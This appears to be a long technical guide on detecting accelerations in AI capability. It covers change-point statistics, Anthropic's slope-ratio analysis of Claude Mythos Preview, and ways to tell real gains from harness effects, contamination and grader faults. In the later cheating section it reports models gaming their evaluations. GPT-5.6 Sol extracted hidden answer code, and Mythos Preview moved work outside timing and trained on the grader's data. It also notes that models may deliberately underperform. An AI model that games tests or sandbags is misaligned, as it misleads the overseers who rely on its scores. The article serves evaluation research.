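The last row is a standard textbook setting. It suits a factory that measures hundreds of parts a day, but an AI evaluator has so few releases to measure that an alarm would take more than two years. A setting that gave a quicker alarm would also give more false ones. CUSUM is still efficient for small shifts. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the trend gives a false alarm about every 370 releases and needs 44 releases on average to detect the same shift.

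An acceleration is easier to detect than a fixed shift, because each new model is further above the old trend line than the last. If the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations, a running sum that subtracts 0.5 from each distance reaches 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8, passing a threshold of 5 at the fourth release. At four releases a year, detection still takes about a year. Pooling all developers' frontier models gives more data points per year, though it can hide an acceleration at a single company.

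These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the old trend and the normal scatter around it. If the evaluator estimates both from eight earlier models, the trend line may be slightly too flat. Every later model would then seem to be above it, and false alarms would come sooner than the table shows.

### Checking after every release

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. Repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 19% after ten. With enough checks, it approaches certainty. Refitting two lines after every release has the same problem. CUSUM will also give a false alarm eventually, but its threshold controls how long that takes on average.

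Some tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the evaluator checks. One type works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each release, multiply the stake by the probability of the result if the trend had shifted, divided by its probability if the trend had not. For normally distributed distances and a shift of one standard deviation, this factor is e^(x − 0.5).
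3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If nothing has changed, the expected stake is always 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. In the nine-release example, the stake falls to 0.3 after four releases, rises to 16 after eight and reaches 55 after nine, so the alarm comes at the same release as with CUSUM.

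CUSUM adds up the bet's exponent, x − 0.5, but never lets the sum fall below zero. The bet has no such floor, so it can be slow to detect a change that comes late. After 20 releases with no change, the stake would typically be around 0.00005, and a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 26 releases to raise it to 20. An evaluator who expects a long quiet period may prefer CUSUM, while one whose alarm would trigger a decision with serious consequences may prefer the bet's permanent limit on the chance of a false alarm.

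### Watching many signals

Watching many signals at once also makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator tests 40 independent signals at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the average number of false alarms is two.

Signals from related benchmarks aren't independent. If 40 of them were equivalent to only six independent ones, in line with Lizka's rough estimate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. But related signals tend to produce false alarms together, so an evaluator shouldn't treat several simultaneous alarms as separate confirmations.

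The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of signals. With 40 signals, each needs a p-value below 0.00125. This brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5% or less but misses more real changes. For a signal that has truly moved by three standard errors, the chance of detection falls from 85% to 41%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. All signals up to the last one that passes count as alarms. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.003 and the rest are above 0.05, all three count as alarms, while only the first does under Bonferroni's procedure. The limit holds for independent signals and some kinds of correlated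 ones.

Neither correction works unless the evaluator also counts the unreported tests. Someone who tries every combination of five breakpoints, four sets of benchmarks and two scales has run 40 analyses, even if only one appears in the final document.

### The slope ratio of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses a slope ratio to assess whether the company's models had begun to improve faster. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which the policy describes as compressing two years of progress into one.

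Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI or AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models link the internal and external scores, so AECI values aren't comparable with the public ECI. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's result without its internal benchmarks.

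Anthropic based the trend only on its own frontier models, using the highest-scoring configuration of each. It calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, getting values from 1.86 to 4.3. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at the next model, Opus 4.6.

As in the seven-model example, the latest breakpoint gives the highest ratio and uses the least data. The late segment contains only Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and Mythos Preview, announced 61 days later. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later with the same score, the late slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio about 2.9. A ratio that depends this much on an announcement date is weak evidence about the speed of research.

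In one of several checks, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. In another, it refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. This second check is the right test for false alarms, but Anthropic published no false alarm rate from it. The card describes the ratio as relatively stable, but elsewhere says that the size of the bend varied significantly when Anthropic changed the data and methods.

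Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, but with large error bars. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so they gave little information about how far its ability exceeded their difficulty. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasize or hide the model's strengths.

### What caused the bend

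A slope ratio can't show why progress sped up. Better training methods, more computing power, a larger model, a change in which benchmarks developers target, and AI help with research could each produce the same curve. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

The first is that the company could trace the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

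The second argument is that any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research. This is a good reason not to judge Mythos Preview by the slope, but earlier models may still have contributed to the bend.

Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

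This argument depends on how strongly the pace of progress responds to researchers' productivity. Suppose progress speeds up by a factor of uᵉ when productivity rises by a factor of u. If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an e of about 0.40, in which case a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to double the pace. The fourfold figure is also uncertain, because it comes from an informal poll of employees who chose to take part, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

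The fourth reason is that when Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Some apparent discoveries were the model reliably carrying out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

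The interviews are the strongest of the four reasons because they address the cause directly. The other three make an AI-driven doubling less plausible but don't rule it out. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

### Later models

If the pace had permanently increased, later models should have moved further and further above the old line. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should have stayed about the same distance above the old line or returned to it.

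| Model | Month in 2026 | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | May | On the trend |
| Mythos 5 | June | Above it by a similar amount to Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | Above it |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by about 13.6 points a year. At that pace, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error.

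In his blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its larger size. A move to a larger class of model would produce one jump and leave the pace of progress in smaller models unchanged. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview speeds up research. Anthropic had given its staff an early version of Mythos Preview only seven weeks before it released Opus 4.7, which left little time for Mythos Preview to affect Opus 4.7's development.

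Opus 4.8 continued the pattern, though Anthropic scored it on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches. It got 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same 11. Mythos Preview's 4.2-point lead over Opus 4.7 was close to the roughly 4.5 points implied by their distances from the trend in the earlier analysis. The slope ratio didn't change, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that advance its frontier.

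Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released to the public with additional safeguards as Fable 5, did advance the frontier. Anthropic interpreted its similar distance from the old line as evidence that capability was still improving at a roughly constant rate. The result is consistent with that, but two months is too short to distinguish the old pace from a doubled one. The old pace of 13.6 points a year adds 2.3 points in two months, while a doubled pace adds 4.5. The 95% interval for Mythos 5's score runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which is much wider than the difference between those gains. Some of the error probably affects both Mythos models equally and cancels out in a comparison, but the intervals alone don't show how much.

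Opus 5 scored 162.1, slightly above Mythos 5's 161.3, and was the first Opus model above the trend. This weakens the explanation based on size, because an Opus model matched the larger class. Anthropic didn't consider it a further acceleration, but described the picture as "not conclusive". It also left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, despite its nominally record score, because the difference from Mythos 5 was well within the error. Including it would probably have lowered the recent slope, since a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is only 7 points a year.

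A CUSUM or a betting test would be hard to run on these scores as published. Each time Anthropic adds models or evaluations, it refits the whole index, which slightly changes older models' scores. The number of benchmarks behind each score also varies, from 67 for Mythos 5 to 40 for Opus 5. An evaluator would have to recalculate every distance from the trend after each refit, or keep one version of the index fixed and accept that its benchmarks will become too easy.

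Anthropic also compared the trend with internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, which it publishes only in part. These showed no sudden change when staff began using Opus 5. They showed a substantial benefit for well-defined tasks, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgment, but no sustained doubling of overall progress. Such measures can help identify the cause of a change in pace, which the AECI can't do even with many more models.

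## Telling a capability change from a measurement change

Evaluators have to check that a model improved before asking why. A score can also rise because they changed how they run or grade the model, test items leaked into the training data, the model cheated, or a company replaced the model without changing its name. Any of these can trigger the alarms described in the earlier sections, but they tend to leave different evidence.

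| What changed | Trace within one benchmark | Trace between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Older models shift too when rerun, mostly on tasks that need the changed part | Benchmarks that share the harness move together |
| Token or time budget | Fewer attempts end at the limit, and long tasks gain most | Benchmarks with long tasks rise, others stay put |
| Grader | The same answers get different marks | Benchmarks that share the grader move together |
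| Faulty items | No model solves some items, or weak models solve them as often as strong ones | Correlations with other benchmarks weaken |
| Leaked items | A group of items jumps to near-certain success, hard ones included | A high residual on the leaked benchmark alone |
| Cheating | Successes on tasks far harder than the model's other successes | High residuals where the grader is easy to exploit |
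| Silent model change | Two runs of the "same" model disagree by more than chance | A shift that begins on one date |

None of these traces is conclusive, because a new ability can produce most of them as well.

### Harness and budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

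| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points under the Standard harness and by about 3 under the other, where there is little room left to improve. More effort doesn't always help, since Astra scored higher with none than with a little.

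Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 54.9 points, not 92.1. An alarm would therefore have been right about Astra but would have overstated the jump. Sol also gains from a better harness. Its score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retains reasoning and condenses old messages, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

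Studies disagree about how large harness effects usually are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of only 0 to 8 points, though one harness could use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order under all three harness settings. One likely reason for the disagreement is that some harnesses don't give the model everything the task requires. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Differences between well-connected harnesses are probably much smaller.

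Harness effects can be small enough to confuse with noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness altered the same median share. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun, while the largest difference between harnesses was 4 tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a harness can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. An evaluator who compares success rates task by task could mistake this for a change in the model's abilities.

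Time limits also affect scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic then raised the limit to four hours, about four times the original, and applied fixes from the benchmark's next version. The score rose to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much the extra time contributed. A fixed time limit also makes the score depend on server speed, because a slower server completes fewer steps. Counting the attempts that end at the limit is a quick way to check for this.

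### Graders and faulty items

A new grader can change scores even when the answers stay the same. Anthropic found that the model it used to grade two tests of scientific figures sometimes failed to produce a readable verdict, especially after long answers with many tool calls. These failures lowered the tested models' scores, and would have had the largest effect on models that used tools heavily. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and reran all its earlier models, which keeps the comparison fair.

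A stricter grader can also change the ranking. *SWE-ABS* (2026) extended the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to catch plausible but wrong fixes. The five leading coding agents lost 14.56 points on average, and the top agent fell to fifth place.

Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

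- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that the task leaves open. One imports a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a correct fix with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task doesn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview scores 93.9%, so it must solve more than 50 of them. It may be good at guessing what the tests require, or it may have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks.

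Anthropic disputes that memorization explains its models' gains. It used a model to estimate how likely each solution was to be memorized, and removed every problem where any compared model's solution looked suspect. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of each of three SWE-bench versions and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before the removal, the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. Recall may still help Mythos Preview solve some faulty tasks, but it doesn't account for most of the lead.

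OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, so a score above 70% isn't a sign of leaked answers.

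Faulty items distort rankings in mathematics too. About 8.8% of GSM8K's questions have errors, including one where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second of eleven models after the faulty items were removed, and that its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. Even if the model had failed every removed question, removing them would have raised its score only to 88.7% (80.9 / 91.2), so another change must have contributed to the rise.

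### How a leak imitates a gain on hard tasks

Suppose a model solves each of 100 hard tasks with probability 0.02. Its successor scores 10.8%, for one of three reasons:

| What happened | Success rates on the 100 tasks | Expected score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks leaked | 90% on ten tasks, 2% on the rest | 2% |
| The model learned a skill that ten tasks need | 90% on ten tasks, 2% on the rest | 10.8% |
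| The model improved at everything | 10.8% on every task | 10.8% |

Repeated attempts can distinguish a broad gain from a leak or a new skill, but they can't tell the leak and the new skill apart. The new tasks can distinguish those two, provided that a tenth of the new tasks also need the skill.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports what happened when benchmarks were deliberately leaked into training data. A small Qwen model trained only on clean data averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Adding three copies of those benchmarks to the training data raised the average to 53.3%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40%. On Minerva MATH, the contaminated model scored 44.5%, while a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%. Someone who saw only these scores could easily attribute the gains to a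 better training method.

According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), memorized items produce "peaked" output distributions, in which the model gives one continuation a very high probability. Models are also confident on items they can solve without memorization, so a peaked distribution is most useful as a sign of memorization on items that should be hard for the model.

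Sometimes a model can reproduce a test from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions and 80.1% of the GSM8K questions with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%.

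The paper then marks every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is a better measure of how much of the tests ERNIE had seen than of how much that raised its scores. On GSM8K, its score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it hadn't recited only 19.9% of the questions, and it answered about 86% of those correctly. Either it also memorized questions that it didn't recite, or it could have solved most of the test without the leak.

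### Fresh and rewritten items

The usual way to estimate score inflation is to compare accuracy on published items with accuracy on new ones. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K and looked for models that did worse on them. But new questions may be harder, so ConStat (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares a model's difference in accuracy with that of reference models.

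Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used the ConStat data to test a similar measure:

leak signal = (published − rewritten accuracy, suspect model) − (published − rewritten accuracy, clean model)

The subtraction is essential because rewriting can make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, rewriting lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. Without a clean model for comparison, nearly every model would have looked contaminated.

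The data include eight models deliberately trained on leaked test questions. Their average signal was 18.7 points, and the method flagged six of them. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on the legitimate training questions, though two is too few to establish a false alarm rate. It missed all eight models trained on the rewritten questions, because they did no better on the originals. Comparing scores on the rewritten questions with scores on entirely new ones exposed that leak, with a signal of 33.4 points.

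Xiao and Cheng found that switching to rewritten items barely changed the ranking of 47 public models (correlation 0.997). This is reassuring for comparisons between models from the same period, but less reassuring for an alarm about progress over time. If leaked items had raised the scores of all new models equally, the order of those models would have stayed the same, but the index would still have bent upwards.

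MaxxBench, a more recent test, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without results from a clean model on both versions, it's unclear how much of these drops is due to overfitting and how much to extra difficulty.

The same paper has more direct evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and sets no vocal ranges. When the experimenters asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

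Rewritten items can also provide evidence that memorization didn't inflate a model's score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs of CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. It altered 100 of them so that the correct answers changed, and Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the altered version. Memorized answers therefore probably added little to the original scores, unless the alterations made the questions easier. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, because it couldn't write equivalent variants for most questions.

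*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a new question may come from a document the model has already read, or may follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. An evaluator can also look for leaks across benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this by testing whether scores become inflated after a benchmark's release.

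### Cheating and the time horizon

Cheating can make a capability estimate almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

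| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on a small number of long tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 30-hour tasks. Three succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and four fail. The model's success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 60% if they count as successes. The estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time is therefore below 30 hours under the first two rules and above 30 hours under the third.

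Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success rewards a different skill from the one the task is meant to test. Discarding these attempts removes the hardest tasks, where models have the most reason to cheat. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

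Mythos Preview used two new tricks when Anthropic tested it on research tasks. In one, the model had to make a program faster and moved the work outside the timed section. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts, and people checked every attempt with a maximum score. A model may also underperform deliberately, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks an ability.

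### Silent changes to hosted models

Evaluators reach most frontier models through an API, so they can't see which weights produced a response. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Auditors still cite that paper, for example in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which is about services that pass queries on to another company's model.

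Gao and colleagues (2024) framed the question as model equality testing, which means testing whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as a reference model's. Suppose a model answers a one-word question with "blue" in 300 of 500 attempts one month and 250 of 500 the next. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur only about 0.15% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies the idea to open models, where the auditor can run the original as a reference. For example, it tests whether a provider has secretly switched to a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

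*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead compares a service with its own past, so it needs no reference copy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also did this, recording the probabilities of a single output token every hour for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers. It flagged a suspected change when the difference between one set of 24 samples and the next stood out from the service's normal variation. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability.

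These tests are sensitive to any change, including ones that don't affect ability. A slightly different system prompt could shift the probability of "blue" without changing any benchmark score. Evaluators can use the tests to date a change and avoid treating results from before and after it as coming from one model.

### What to do after an alarm

An evaluator can rule out most of these causes in five steps, with the cheaper checks first:

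1. **Rerun an older model on the current harness.** If its score has risen too, part of the gain comes from the measurement. The weights must be the same as before, so a saved copy of an open model is a safer choice than a hosted one. If possible, the new model should also run on the old harness, because a change can help one model more than another, as the extra time on Terminal-Bench seems to have done.
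2. **Repeat both models with new seeds.** This shows how much of the difference is luck.
3. **Read transcripts,** starting with the tasks that only the new model solved. They can reveal cheating, recited answers, grading errors and attempts that ran out of time.
4. **Test both models on fresh items.** The older model shows whether the new items are harder.
5. **Look for the gain in a different kind of task,** with another harness and grader, so that a flaw in the original benchmark can't reappear.

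Suppose a new model, B, scores 66% on a benchmark of 200 command-line tasks, while the previous best model, A, has a recorded score of 50%. The gap is much larger than the trend would suggest and sets off an alarm.

| Check | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on record | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| A rerun on the current harness | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| Average of five runs each | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
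| Cheated attempts counted as failures | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 200 fresh tasks | 52% | 56% | 4 points |

The new harness accounts for 6 of the 16 points, cheating for 4 and luck for 1. The two models score 3 and 4 points lower on the fresh tasks, so those tasks are probably a little harder and there is little sign of a leak.

The remaining 4 points might still be due to chance. If the difference between the two models' success rates has a standard deviation of 35 points from task to task, the standard error over 200 tasks is 35 / √200, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 9 points. Halving the standard error would take 800 fresh tasks, which would be expensive to write.

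The transcripts suggest that B recovers better from its own mistakes during long tasks. If so, it should also do better at long spreadsheet analyses, which use different tools and human graders. The evaluator therefore runs 200 of these, and B leads by 6 points, with the same standard error. The two results together give a lead of 5 points with a standard error of about 1.8, which is unlikely to be chance. B has improved, but by roughly a third as much as the alarm suggested.

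## Changing the evaluation after an alarm

Confirming model B's gain took 200 new tasks in one domain and 200 in another, which is too much work to repeat for every alarm. An evaluator can instead respond in stages, starting with a small test aimed at the signal that changed.

| What set off the alarm | Response | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| First successes on tasks no model had solved | More attempts at those tasks and similar ones | How often the model succeeds, and on how many tasks |
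| Scores close to the maximum | Harder or new items | How far the ability extends |
| A high residual on one benchmark | Tests in a different domain | Whether the gain is narrow or broad |
| A gain on a dangerous task | Testing by experts | Whether the model can help with real work |
| A steeper index | An earlier full evaluation | Whether the gain holds across the battery |

After each stage, the evaluator updates the probability that capability has changed, then either moves on to a more expensive test or returns to the normal schedule. A record of every alarm, including those that later tests did not confirm, lets the evaluator estimate the false alarm rate.

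### Setting the threshold

Ignoring the chance that the follow-up test is itself wrong, it is worth running when

probability of a change × loss from missing it > cost of the test

Suppose missing a change would cost $400,000. A batch of repeated attempts costs $20,000, so it is worth running if the probability of a change is above 5%. An expert evaluation costs $120,000, so it is worth running if the probability is above 30%. In the earlier slope-ratio detector example, an alarm raised the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, which would justify the repeated attempts but not the expert evaluation. If the attempts detect 80% of real changes and give a false positive in 10% of cases where nothing has changed, a positive result raises the probability to 68%, which is enough to justify the expert evaluation.

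The same costs determine how sensitive the alarm should be. The next table assumes 100 releases, 10 of which contain a real change. The signal has a standard deviation of 1, and a real change raises it by 2 on average.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed changes | Total cost if a follow-up costs $20,000 | Total cost if it costs $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 0.7 | $1.0 million | $4.7 million |
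| 1 | 14 | 1.6 | $1.1 million | $3.4 million |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | $2.1 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.4 | $3.4 million | $3.6 million |

The best of these thresholds is 0.5 with the cheap follow-up, even though three quarters of its alarms are false, and 2 with the expensive one. An evaluator who used 2 for both out of statistical habit would have about twice the necessary expected loss in the cheap case. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm missing a dangerous capability would do, but the choice of threshold depends only on the ratio of that harm to the cost of a follow-up, so a rough estimate of the ratio is a reasonable start.

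### Choosing the most informative items

If the response is to run more items, IRT can help choose them. Write P for the chance that a model solves an item. The amount that the item reveals about the model's ability, called its Fisher information, is

information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

At a slope of 1, an item the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information, and one it solves 95% of the time provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so an evaluator needs 100 items of the first kind or 526 of the second to reach a standard error of 0.2. Doubling the slope quadruples the information.

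Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a version of this formula that also allows for guessing in a method called ATLAS:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and an item of about that difficulty.
2. Update the estimate after each answer.
3. Calculate how much information each remaining item would provide at the new estimate, and pick one of the top five at random. The random choice keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of question.
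4. Stop when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, after at least 30 and at most 500 items.

Li and colleagues estimated the items' difficulties and slopes from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, then tested the method on models they had left out. The table compares the method, with a standard error limit of 0.1, to using 100 randomly chosen items. Most models' abilities lie between −3 and 3.

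| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

Someone who only wants the headline score can use fewer items but won't get a better estimate. The calculated precision also seems overstated on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A true standard error of 0.1 would give an average error of about 0.08, but the errors on these two benchmarks were twice that.

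Adaptive selection can also make ordinary progress easier to see, because it can reduce the score fluctuations that hide small improvements. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested six models on six benchmarks throughout training. They measured how much each score moved up and down between checkpoints, relative to its net change over the whole run. With 100 items per benchmark, the result was 19.8 for accuracy on random items and 6.1 for their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking. With 10 items, Fluid Benchmarking scores fluctuated about as much (10.7) as accuracy on 500 random items (10.2).

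To separate the effects of IRT and item selection, Hofmann and colleagues also calculated IRT abilities from randomly chosen items. With 100 items, the fluctuation was 17.8, so most of the reduction came from choosing items adaptively. IRT itself mainly improved predictions of models' rankings on a different benchmark of the same ability. The adaptive method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

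An evaluator can instead use the same small set of items for every model. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues estimate how well each item separates models that know the answer from models that don't. They group items with similar properties and keep one from each group. Using results from 213 models, they predicted scores on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark from 2.5% of its items, with an average error of 1.2%. Across five benchmarks, the average error was 2.7% using accuracy on the subset alone, and 2.3% when they combined it with predictions for the remaining items. Scores on a fixed subset are easier to compare across models, but some items will be too easy or too hard for any given model.

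Counting items can be misleading when some cost far more to run than others. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question about errors in tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions, so they divide each item's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use. This cut the tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items regardless of their information did not work well.

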